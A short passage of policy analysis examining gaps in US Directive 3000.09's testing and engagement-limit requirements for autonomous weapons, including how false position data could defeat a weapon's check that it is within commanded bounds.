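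Directive 3000.09 comes closest, because its tests have to include adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. However, the tests cover the whole weapon, so a weapon with a faulty estimate of its own risk could pass if a human operator or a fixed limit caught the error. The directive also requires a weapon to stop, or to get further input from its operator, if it cannot complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. The weapon has to recognise when this happens, and an enemy could prevent that by feeding it a false position.
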